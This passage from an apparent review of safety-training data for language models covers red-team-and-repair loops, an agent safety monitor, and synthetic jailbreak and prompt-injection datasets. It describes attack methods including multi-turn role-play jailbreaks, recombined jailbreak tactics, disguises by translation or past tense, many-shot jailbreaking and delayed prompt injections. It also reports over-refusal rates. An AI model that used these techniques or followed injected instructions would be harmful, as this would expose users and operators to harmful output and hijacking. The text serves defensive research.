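Finally, developers have to keep some data out of training so they can test on it. Zheng and colleagues take their attacks from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. They set aside 128 of its requests to compare candidate models and keep a separate set of 2,000 for the final evaluation.

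### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft began releasing its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, in April 2024. It ran the loop of red-teaming and retraining on them largely with human red-teamers. It started from public safety datasets and improved them, partly by having GPT-4 rewrite the responses. It then built its own datasets for specific risks that the red team reported, and used them for SFT or preference training, depending on which worked better.

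The red team was independent of the training team, and its categories of harm didn't necessarily match those in the training data. It imitated both an ordinary user who simply asks for harmful content and a more determined one who tries encodings, public jailbreaks or gradual escalation. The team used GPT-4 as the attacker in some of the longer conversations. People ran the escalation attacks by hand and corrected the automatic scores where necessary.

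After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts, but Microsoft had designed many of the fixes around that team's findings. The comparison is also between models with all of the safety training and models with none of it, so it doesn't separate the effect of the patches from that of the public data. On a separate automated jailbreak test, the three Phi-3 models had defect rates of 10.7 to 12.3%, close to Gemma 7B's 11.4% and Llama 3 8B's 13.0%.

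Microsoft's red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. Microsoft doesn't list multi-turn role-play among the scenarios for the original Phi-3 tests.

### Repairing the reward model as well

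Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, scores the main model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, a patch to the main model alone may not last, because further training pushes the model back towards that response.

Liang and colleagues designed ARES to find failures in both the main model and the reward model. An attacking model assembles each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one prompt, the persona is a forensics expert preparing a courtroom demonstration about faked video. The attacker also writes a harmful response and a safe one. A judge scores the main model's answer, while the reward model scores the attacker's two responses. Prompts that draw harmful answers go into the main model's repair data,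 and examples that the reward model scores wrongly go into the reward model's. If both models fail on an example, it goes into both sets.

The search begins with 500 rounds of random combinations. After that, each successful attack raises the weight $w$ of the ingredients that went into it:

$$w' = \min\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{RM}}}{40},\,1\right)\right),\; 0.15\right)$$

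Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm score and $s_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. Suppose an ingredient has a weight of 0.05 and the judge gives the response a 5. The weight rises to 0.06 if the reward model's score is 0, and to 0.07 if it is 40 or more. The search therefore moves towards prompts that both models get wrong, and the cap of 0.15 keeps a single ingredient from dominating.

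ARES repairs the reward model before the main model, because the main model's training depends on the reward model's scores. Both repairs include general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset for reducing over-refusal. The main model in the experiments had only 1.7 billion parameters. Finding 4,000 failures took nine hours on eight GPUs, and the repairs took another four hours.

As a baseline, the team ran the same two repairs with 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset. HarmBench and StrongReject are public sets of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

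| Test | Before repair | General safety data | Discovered failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safe responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 48 | 61 | 56 |

Training on the discovered failures gave better safety results than training on the general dataset, with fewer than half as many examples, even on the general dataset's own test. When ARES kept choosing ingredients at random instead of favouring the ones that worked, the repaired model scored 88% on HarmBench and 91% on StrongReject, no better than with the general data. The advantage therefore seems to have come from concentrating on weak spots. These results are the most direct evidence for patching the failures that red teams find, though they come from one small model.

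Repairing the reward model probably helped too. The HarmBench score was 86% with 3,000 failures and only the main model repaired, and 91% with 2,000 failures and both models repaired. Even the weaker version did better than training on the same number of prompts from three other automated red-teaming methods, which scored 81 to 83%. Models trained on those prompts also refused 13 to 19% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 9% for ARES.

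### Accepting only repairs that keep the model useful

Patching one failure can cause another. The Virginia Tech model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests after its second stage of training. Zheng and colleagues deal with this by trying many repairs and rejecting those that do too much damage.

In each round of ReSI, three automated methods attack the current model. The program then pairs each source of attacks with each of three training methods and tests the pairs in short runs, usually with 512 successful attacks. The training methods are the critiques and reinforcement learning described above, and SFT on harmful requests matched with harmless ones. The two best combinations go on to full training, and GPT-4o helps choose revisions when the results fall short.

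A candidate can replace the current model only if it meets three conditions:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{new}} < \text{ASR}_{\text{current}}, \qquad B_{\text{new}} \geq B_0 - 0.03, \qquad I_{\text{new}} \geq I_0 - 0.03$$

$B$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, $I$ is its accuracy in following instructions, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. Because the last two conditions refer to the original model rather than the current one, small losses can't add up from round to round. If several candidates pass, the loop selects the one that lowers attack success the most. If none passes, the loop stops.

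In one recorded search, SFT on 4,092 examples reduced the share of test prompts on which Qwen3.6-27B followed the instructions from 98% to 92%, so ReSI rejected the update. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint raised that share to 96% and cut the success rate of H-CoT, an attack that hijacks the model's reasoning about safety, from 26% to 4%. ReSI accepted this version.

X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack, is the cleanest test of the result because it was not used in training or selection. The table compares ReSI with A3, an automated method that trains on paired harmful and harmless requests, and MAGIC, which trains an attacker and the model together. All values are percentages, and the first four numeric columns show attack success rates.

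| Model | Before | A3 | MAGIC | ReSI | Harmless requests answered, before and after ReSI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 | 64.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100.0 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 | 58.5 | – | 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

MAGIC matched ReSI on Qwen but barely helped DeepSeek, which supports the idea that the right repair depends on the model. The best source of attacks, or combination of sources, also changed each round for all three models that went through more than one. But after one to three accepted rounds, no further candidate repair passed.

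The acceptance test doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning, and Ministral's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. The test's samples are also small. With 50 harmless requests, a candidate can refuse one more than the original model and still pass, but not two, so chance can decide the outcome. Some of these requests also appear in the final XSTest evaluation, so the last column of the table is less independent of the acceptance test than the X-Teaming results are.

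*Safin-1.5* (2026), by the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how much usefulness a model can still lose. The team first moved hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge into removable parts of a 35-billion-parameter model. It then applied ReSI, training the full model but attacking and testing the version without those parts, because it would release that version. The success rate of the H-CoT attack fell from 64% to 14%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered also fell, from 95.2% to 86.8%.

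The team mainly compares Safin-1.5 with the older Safin-1, which answered 88.4% of the requests, and this makes the loss look much smaller than it was. The drop of 8.4 points is nearly three times the tolerance in the original ReSI experiments, so either the validation sample missed it or the team set the test differently. The four leading models in the comparison, which include GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, answered at least 98.8% of the same requests, but X-Teaming succeeded against them 57 to 85% of the time, compared with 32% for Safin-1.5.

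A3 and ReSI both reduced H-CoT's success rate to 14% from the same starting point, but ReSI's model was more useful. It followed the instructions in 87.1% of test prompts, compared with 72.5% for A3's model.

### Patching a monitor for agents

The same approach can repair a safety monitor. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a model to monitor an agent, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. Before each action, the monitor lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops it. The monitor can fail in the same two ways as a safety-tuned model, by missing a harmful action or blocking a harmless one, although this training doesn't fine-tune the agent itself.

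The researchers ran the monitor on its training data, grouped its mistakes by type and had GPT-5.6 write new scenarios for those types. This produced 328 unsafe trajectories (records of an agent's steps). Another 184 filled gaps in the list of violations, including types that the recorded agents rarely committed. GPT-5.6 also reviewed the scenarios and their labels.

Each of the 512 unsafe trajectories is paired with a harmless version that is identical up to the action that breaks the rules. At that point the harmless version changes a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. A monitor that learned to stop whenever personal data appeared would block both, so to tell them apart it has to base its decision on the action itself. The red-teamed data therefore correct excessive caution as well as missed violations.

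On five public benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter StepSafe failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe trajectories and left 80.0% of safe ones alone. StepGuard, the strongest earlier open-source monitor by the combined score, had rates of 32.7% and 78.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than both, at 18.0% and 82.5%. Much of StepSafe's improvement came from its training method, but a version that Gu and colleagues trained without the red-teamed trajectories did worse on every measure. The benchmarks contained none of those trajectories, so the benefit extended beyond the patched cases.

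StepSafe is weaker evidence for repeating the loop. The team built the data in three rounds, but used one of the later two to recheck the scenarios and the other to rewrite their messages in more natural language.

### Whether fewer discoveries mean fewer failures

Liang and colleagues attacked their repaired system a second time, and the share of attempts that found a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They take this as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. One objection is that the repair targeted exactly the kinds of failure that these attacks find. Suppose users try two equally common kinds of attack, each with a success rate of 63.5%, and the red team knows only one. If the patch reduces that one's success rate to 4.3% and doesn't affect the other, the average success rate is still 33.9%.

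On the other benchmarks, ARES did better than this worst case, but not as well as the headline figure suggests. Discoveries fell by a factor of about 15, while unsafe responses fell by a factor of five on HarmBench, from 25% to 5%, and seven on StrongReject, from 21% to 3%. The improvement carried over to prompts that the attacker hadn't written, but it was smaller, and most of these tests were of the same general type. Liang and colleagues limit their method to single-turn text attacks and say that it isn't designed for adversarial suffixes, which PEZ generates. They leave tool use and code generation to future research.

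ReSI gives a stronger answer because X-Teaming differs so much from the attacks in its training data. X-Teaming's average success rate across the four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, so patching did more than teach the models to recognise old prompts. But a gap remains between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. After training, Ministral failed on 2.6% of WildJailbreak requests and on 27.7% of X-Teaming's targets. Part of this gap arises because X-Teaming can try up to ten plans for each target, with up to seven turns in each. A developer who looked only at the WildJailbreak figure would still badly underestimate what a determined attacker could get.

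Liang and colleagues say that the remaining 4.3% often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous situations, where people could disagree about whether an answer was helpful or harmful. They argue that removing these cases would make the model overly cautious. This is plausible, since models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, and the resemblance is closest when requests are ambiguous. Their scoring also encourages caution. If only a clean refusal counts as safe, a vague or partial answer to an ambiguous question counts as a failure, and the way to fix it is to refuse.

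They didn't test the claim by training on the remaining failures. In the closest experiment, they left the over-refusal data out of the repair mixture. Safe responses on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless requests on XSTest nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. ReSI's results on Qwen and DeepSeek suggest that this tradeoff isn't fixed, since attacks succeeded less often and the models also answered more harmless requests.

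## The case for covering known forms of attack with synthetic examples

Patching can only fix failures that someone has already found. Red teams often find few, and those few tend to look alike because the same people or the same program produced them. The Virginia Tech team, for instance, had 889 patched failures in a set of more than 117,000 examples. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should generate many examples of each known form of attack before anyone tries it on the new model. Language models make such examples easy to produce, and attackers can read about the same techniques as defenders.

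Who writes the attacks also limits their variety. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) compared 500 prompts written by crowdworkers for a public red-teaming dataset with about 16,850 prompts from ordinary chatbot users. The crowdworkers' prompts averaged 1.8 jailbreak tactics each, compared with 6.3 for the users' prompts. The comparison favours the users somewhat, because the researchers had kept only prompts that got a harmful response from a test model. Still, nobody had asked these users to jailbreak a model, and they used tactics missing from earlier lists of jailbreaks.

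### Collecting tactics from real conversations

WildTeaming, the method that Jiang and colleagues built on this finding, first collects tactics and then recombines them. The collection has four steps:

1. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chats. They gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept those that drew a harmful response.
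2. They read about 200 of these prompts and named 35 tactics.
3. GPT-4 read every prompt, extracted the plain request underneath, and listed the tactics around it. For each tactic it quoted the relevant passage, and it wrote a definition for any that were new.
4. An embedding model grouped the definitions by meaning, which reduced 105,438 recorded uses of a tactic to 5,688 clusters.

Some tactics concern style or format, and others set up a fictional context. Less familiar tactics include putting a content warning before the harmful material and disguising the request as humour.

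The program creates an attack by drawing several tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. There are about 31 billion ways to choose three tactics from 5,688, so the variety of attacks no longer depends on how many failures a red team has recorded. A rewrite can easily lose the harmful purpose of the original, so two classifiers discard attacks that are off topic or too mild to matter.

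WildTeaming's advantage over earlier methods is the variety of attacks it finds. When one successful attack per request was enough, WildTeaming succeeded 93.1% of the time on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and PAIR 94.3%. The researchers then measured how often each method found one, two and up to five clearly different successful attacks within 30 attempts. WildTeaming averaged 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. Variety matters because a developer collecting training data needs many different successful attacks, not just the one that would prove a model vulnerable.

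### The four types in WildJailbreak

Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It crosses two distinctions, harmful or harmless and direct or disguised:

| Type | Examples | How the team made the prompt | Target response |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote plain requests in 13 risk categories | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
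| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests that only sound unsafe | Helpful answer by GPT-3.5 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful | 82,728 | Mixtral or GPT-4 rewrote the direct harmful requests with two to seven tactics | The refusal of the direct version |
| Jailbreak-style, harmless | 78,706 | WildTeaming rewrote the direct harmless requests | Answer by GPT-3.5 |

Reusing the refusal from the direct version saves work and trains the model to give the same answer whether or not the request is disguised.

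To test the mixture, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 50,000 of each type of safety data. Safety data made up 40% of the set, or 20% counting only the refusals. They then left out some of the types. The figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better. HarmBench here consists of direct harmful requests, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online.

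| Safety data | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Refused, XSTest harmless | Refused, WildJailbreak harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
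| Jailbreak-style harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training on direct requests alone barely protected the model against disguised ones, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time. This is the study's best evidence for covering known forms of attack. A model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts also complied with 20.8% of direct harmful requests, although these are much easier to recognise. Developers who concentrate on sophisticated attacks may therefore neglect simple ones.

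Without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. The problem barely showed on XSTest, where refusals rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, because its prompts are short and direct. The harmless examples also seem to have helped against real attacks. DAN's success rate was 14.0% with all four types of example and 36.7% with the harmful types alone. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the contrast taught the model to respond to the request instead of its style, but the harmful-only set presumably also contained less data overall.

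They also varied the amount of safety data, this time with 150,000 general examples. Their measure averages the share of harmful requests that fail and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. As few as 2,000 safety examples raised this average a lot, but getting it above 95% took up to 60,000. Scores for general ability changed little in the main experiment. The model trained on all four types lost 1.3 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and gained 0.45 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation on a ten-point scale.

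The 1.7% figure comes from test prompts that WildTeaming generated, so it measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack. DAN's 14.0% is a better measure of resistance to attacks from other sources. This matters for later work because researchers still use WildJailbreak both to train models and to test them. The TRIDENT experiments described below used it as a rival training set in 2025, and ReSI used it for both training and testing in 2026.

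### Building injection examples

Prompt injection follows a simpler pattern than most jailbreaks, so a short program can build the training examples without using a model to invent attacks. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) starts from a public set of ordinary tasks, many of which pair an instruction with data to apply it to. In the paper's example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specify that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The program picks a second task at random, "Do dinosaurs exist?", and adds it to the end of the data.

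The target response is the Python function, exactly as if the question about dinosaurs weren't there. The dispreferred response is the answer to the question. If $c$ and $d$ are the first task's instruction and data, $c'$ is the inserted instruction and $f$ gives the normal response to a task, one DPO record is

$$x = (c,\; d + c'), \qquad y_w = f(c, d), \qquad y_l = f(c')$$

Nobody has to write or judge anything, since both responses already exist in the public dataset. The inserted instruction doesn't need to be harmful either, because the aim is for the model to ignore every instruction in the data. In 90% of the examples the program adds only the new task. In the other 10% it first adds a fake answer to the original task, so that the model might treat that task as finished and move on. This is enough detail for other teams to reproduce the protocol, whereas the Virginia Tech dataset's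 "injection" row is too ambiguous to reproduce.

An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models by SFT on the good response alone. When attackers used automated search to find the most effective injection, they succeeded against Llama 3 8B Instruct 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The training data contained no such attacks. In most of these tests, however, the attacker only had to make the response begin with "Hacked", which is far from what a real attacker would want.

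A larger evaluation then exposed a flaw in the training examples, which always placed the injection at the end. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the original protocol to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model gave no response to it.

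They now put the injection at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% use the fake-answer form, which only works at the end. They also replaced the responses in the public dataset, which an outdated model had written, with responses from the model they were about to train. The table shows the effects of both changes on the 70-billion-parameter model, in percent. InjecAgent and SEP are tests of prompt injection.

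| Position of injection | Who wrote the responses | AgentDojo tasks completed | InjecAgent attacks | SEP attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | – | 59.8 | 53.8 | 99.7 |
| Always last | The model itself | 15.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Varied | The model itself | 84.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Varied | text-davinci-003 | 15.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7 | 28.5 | 36.2 |

When the injection always came last, no InjecAgent attack succeeded, but that means little because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. The 84.5% in the third row is also misleading, because the training also fixed unrelated faults in how this model called its tools. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are more typical. Its AgentDojo score fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

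Outside tests broadly support the method. *RAISED* (2026) evaluated a version called SecAlign++ on a Gemma model. Attack success was close to zero on two agent benchmarks, even though the training data contained no tool calls, and further training mainly made the model less useful. *Heads of Security* (2026) measured attack success rates of 5% for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model and 16% for the undefended model. But when the same study required a different tool-call format, 90 to 95% of the defended model's outputs were invalid, and the usual scoring counts invalid outputs as failed attacks.

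These records teach the model only what to answer, whereas Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasAlign*, add written reasoning about the conflicting instructions.

### Training against many demonstrations in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a real harmful question, and the model continues the pattern by answering it. This attack differs from the one in the Virginia Tech team's repetition examples. Defending against it is difficult because a model that ignored patterns in its prompt would lose the useful ability to learn from examples.

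Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. In the attack examples, an assistant either answers harmful questions or insults the user, at least 8 times and at most 49 or 65, depending on the behaviour. In the last exchange, the assistant responds properly. The loss covers only that response, so the model is not trained to produce the bad answers before it.

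Half of the attack examples mark the invented exchanges with the model's real labels for user and assistant. The other half use made-up labels, because a company that hosts a model can strip the real ones from users' messages, and attackers would then substitute their own. The rest of the data are ordinary conversations of up to 40 exchanges and a few number sequences for the model to continue. Without these, the model would most easily learn to distrust every long prompt.

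With 48 demonstrations and the real labels, the original model responded appropriately to 56% of harmful questions similar to those in the training data, and the trained model to 98%. The rate rose from 71% to 99% for questions from a different dataset and from 4% to 100% for insults, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The model seems to have kept its ability to learn in context after the training. Given up to 64 examples of an unexplained task, labelling each digit of a sequence as odd or even, it did as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where Claude preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. Both models' replies were appropriate, but the trained model had lost some of the explanatory style that its developers had given it.

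The researchers kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, which limits what the experiment can show. Let $L(n)$ be how improbable the model finds the harmful response after $n$ demonstrations, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. The researchers fit a line of the form

$$\log L(n) = a + b\log_2 n$$

where a negative $b$ means that each doubling of the demonstrations makes the harmful response more likely. On the first set of harmful questions, jailbreaks seemed to begin when $\log L$ fell to about 0. For the trained model facing made-up labels, $a = 0.10$ and $b = -0.013$. Since $0.10 - 0.013 \times 8 \approx 0$, they project that the defence would start to fail at around $2^8$, or 256, demonstrations. That would take about 32,000 tokens, a length that many models already accepted. On the other datasets the line was flat or rising, so the projection may be too pessimistic,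 but developers of models with long context windows would need to train on much longer attacks to find out.

### What diversity adds

Generating more examples is easy, but they may all be variations on one idea. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmful prompts by their wording, the kind of harm they involve, and the jailbreak tactic they use. Its pipeline starts from 14 categories of harm and has an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model write a scenario for each. The same model invents characters for each scenario, then asks harmful questions as each character. Characters such as a politician and a hacker will differ in both their phrasing and their aims.

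The next stage disguises the questions with six known jailbreak methods, including translation into less common languages, encryption and rephrasing in the past tense. A disguised version replaces the original only if it gets past Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini writes the safe responses. This produces 26,311 plain examples and 18,773 that include disguised ones.

Wu and colleagues varied each dimension while holding the others roughly constant:

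- For wording, they compared 3,000 varied prompts with 3,000 that used simpler vocabulary or closely resembled each other. Attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 14% after training on the varied prompts and 23 to 27% after training on the others.
- For the kind of harm, they compared two categories with all 14. The narrower set protected slightly better within its own two categories and worse in the rest.
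- For tactics, they disguised the same questions with one method or with the full mixture. On AdvBench prompts rewritten to suit a persona, attacks succeeded 44% of the time before training, 49% after training on past-tense examples alone, and 9% after training on the mixture.

The third result shows both the value of coverage and its limits. Training on past-tense attacks gave no protection against persona attacks. The mixture worked much better, but it contained persona attacks, so the 9% partly reflects training on the same kind of attack. More encouragingly, the mixture also beat past-tense training on past-tense prompts, with attack success of 3% compared with 12%. However, the pipeline had selected disguises that got past a model, so some of the improvement may come from finding failures rather than from variety.

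Wu and colleagues also compared their data with samples of 3,000 harmful prompts from six other datasets. WildJailbreak was the best of these. Averaged over seven test sets, attack success was 7.3% after training on TRIDENT and 10.4% after training on WildJailbreak, though WildJailbreak did slightly better on two of the seven. The comparison covered only WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, not the complete dataset, because the researchers left out its harmless prompts and replaced its responses with ones from their own pipeline.

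A generator can also learn to find a target model's weaknesses. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) train a small model to write harmful requests and test each request on the target model. They then train the generator with DPO, using the requests that draw a harmful response as the preferred texts and the rest as the dispreferred ones. Over three rounds, the share of the generator's requests that succeeded against Vicuna-7B rose from 5.4% to 87.8%.

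Li and colleagues then trained Vicuna on safe responses to these requests. Its average attack success rate on three tests fell from 10.9% to 0.7%. But data from the same generator before it was trained to find failures had already brought the rate down to 2.2%, about 85% of the total improvement. So for a weakly protected model, most of the improvement came from a broad supply of harmful requests, and searching for the model's own failures added a smaller gain. The search was also less effective against a better-protected model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Attack success reached only 8.5%, and the requests' novelty score fell from 35.4 to 2.4, which suggests that the generator had converged on prompts close to ones it had already seen.

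Using several generators might add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this approach with general data rather than safety data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on everyday questions with answers from people, from one model or from several, and then tried to jailbreak the fine-tuned models. They were most worried about responses that a judge rated as both harmful and well written.

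The 8-billion-parameter model was riskiest when trained on answers from a single small source. That version produced 36.3% of the dangerous responses from four versions, including the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a single medium source led to fewer dangerous responses than a single small one, but when there were several sources, larger ones led to more. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each follow a consistent but different safety policy, so mixing their answers sends conflicting signals. They didn't test this explanation. The study also doesn't show what would happen if the answers were refusals, which a developer can standardise even when several models write the prompts.

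### The generator's style and blind spots

The main objection to synthetic attacks is that they reflect the limitations of the model that generated them. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models used a less varied vocabulary than people did when answering the same questions, and that the models' vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. A safety-trained generator may also refuse to write the worst material, as Claude did when the Virginia Tech team asked it for malware. Wu and colleagues avoided refusals by using an uncensored model, but they acknowledge that its small size limited the quality and variety of their data, and that the data may not cover future jailbreak methods.

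WildTeaming answers part of the objection by taking its tactics from people and using models to recombine them. But the wording still comes from Mixtral and GPT-4, and GPT-4 also identified the tactics in the original conversations. Any tactic it missed would be absent from the dataset, no matter how many examples the program generated.

The objection is weaker for answers. In the Meta-SecAlign experiments, training on GPT-5's answers led to far more successful injections than training on the model's own. Chen and colleagues think that training on another model's answers partly teaches the model to imitate a new style. Variety is much less useful in the answers than in the attacks, which the model has to recognise in any form.

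Rules written by people also miss some cases, and adding more examples from the same rule won't cover them. SecAlign, for example, put every injection last. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) found another gap in SecAlign's successor, which inserts a random task, so the wrong answer usually looks nothing like the right one. In the paper's example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, the correct answer is "True", and the injection asks for a multiplication whose answer is "98". A model can learn to reject "98" without learning to resist an injection that asks it to recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1.

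They therefore have a language model write injections whose answers are close to the correct one but wrong, such as "False" in the forecast example, and give the closest cases more weight in training. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, attack success fell from 45.0% with Meta-SecAlign to 7.0%. The new synthetic examples fixed a weakness in the old ones, but only after someone had worked out what the old ones had in common.

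Synthetic examples can also miss attacks that take effect later in a conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that tell an agent to wait for a harmless word from the user before acting. Meta-SecAlign blocked all the immediate injections, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded, all on the later turn. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history and the newest message came from a trusted user. Developers can add delayed injections to their data now that the attack is known, but a recipe that generates only single-turn examples would never have produced one.

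## The case for a small set of selected examples

Trying to cover every known attack produces very large datasets, such as WildJailbreak. Some researchers think that most safety examples are redundant, and that a thousand or so well-chosen ones can make a model nearly as safe while reducing its usefulness less. They mainly argue that a model already learns what harmful content looks like during pretraining, so safety training only has to teach it how to respond. If a few requests for malware are enough to teach it that, another hundred add little. Large sets of refusals also take longer to train on and can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

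### The first experiments

The case for a small set goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 20,000 general examples from Alpaca and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They built the safety examples from harmful questions in Anthropic's published red-teaming data, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the questions into instructions and write the responses, most of which were refusals. They then trained Llama 7B, Llama 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures. None of these models had been through safety training before.

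Bianchi and colleagues found that even 100 safety examples made responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4 to 4.8% of the mixture) were enough for a large improvement. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples, however, the 7-billion-parameter Llama was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. They suspect that the training data had too few examples like those prompts.

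The wording of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions. Some examples are evidently more useful than others, but Bianchi and colleagues chose theirs at random.

### Refusals from every kind of harm

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which of those examples to keep. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, selects examples using two criteria.

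The first selection criterion is what the response does. A classifier sorted the examples into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and ordinary answers. The researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, and refusals of harmful requests worked best. The second is variety. A language model labelled the kinds of harm in each example, and the program drew equally from each kind.

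The table shows how often adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public safety benchmark, got an unsafe response from Llama 2 7B, in percent.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 50.7 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Behaviour-aware sampling | 46.9 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

With 100 or 150 examples, selection lowered attack success by about 7 points. With 500 or more, the difference was under one point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Using 250 random examples also protected the model better than using 150 selected ones. Selection is therefore most useful to a developer who has very few examples. The abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% from 0.05% more training data, but the matching run added 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5%.

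Zhang and colleagues tested behaviour-aware sampling on the safety-trained Llama 3 8B and found that the source of the examples mattered a lot. After fine-tuning without safety data, average attack success was 20.24%. Adding examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, reduced it to 7.50% with random choice and 6.04% with behaviour-aware sampling. Adding examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.23% with random choice and 27.89% with behaviour-aware sampling. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Behaviour-aware sampling avoided most of the increase, but the model was still less safe than it was without safety data.

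DataRx, the paper's own method of filling gaps in the model's refusals, did better with both datasets. With Aegis, attack success fell to 4.31%, and even the examples DataRx chose from BeaverTails left the model safer than no safety data. DataRx finds the gaps by comparing the model's internal representations of the dataset's response and of the model's own response. A simpler alternative is to pick the prompts that the model fails on most often.

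### Covering a model's internal features

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, also look inside a model, but to measure variety. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features represent a recognisable idea, such as biological weapons or punctuation.

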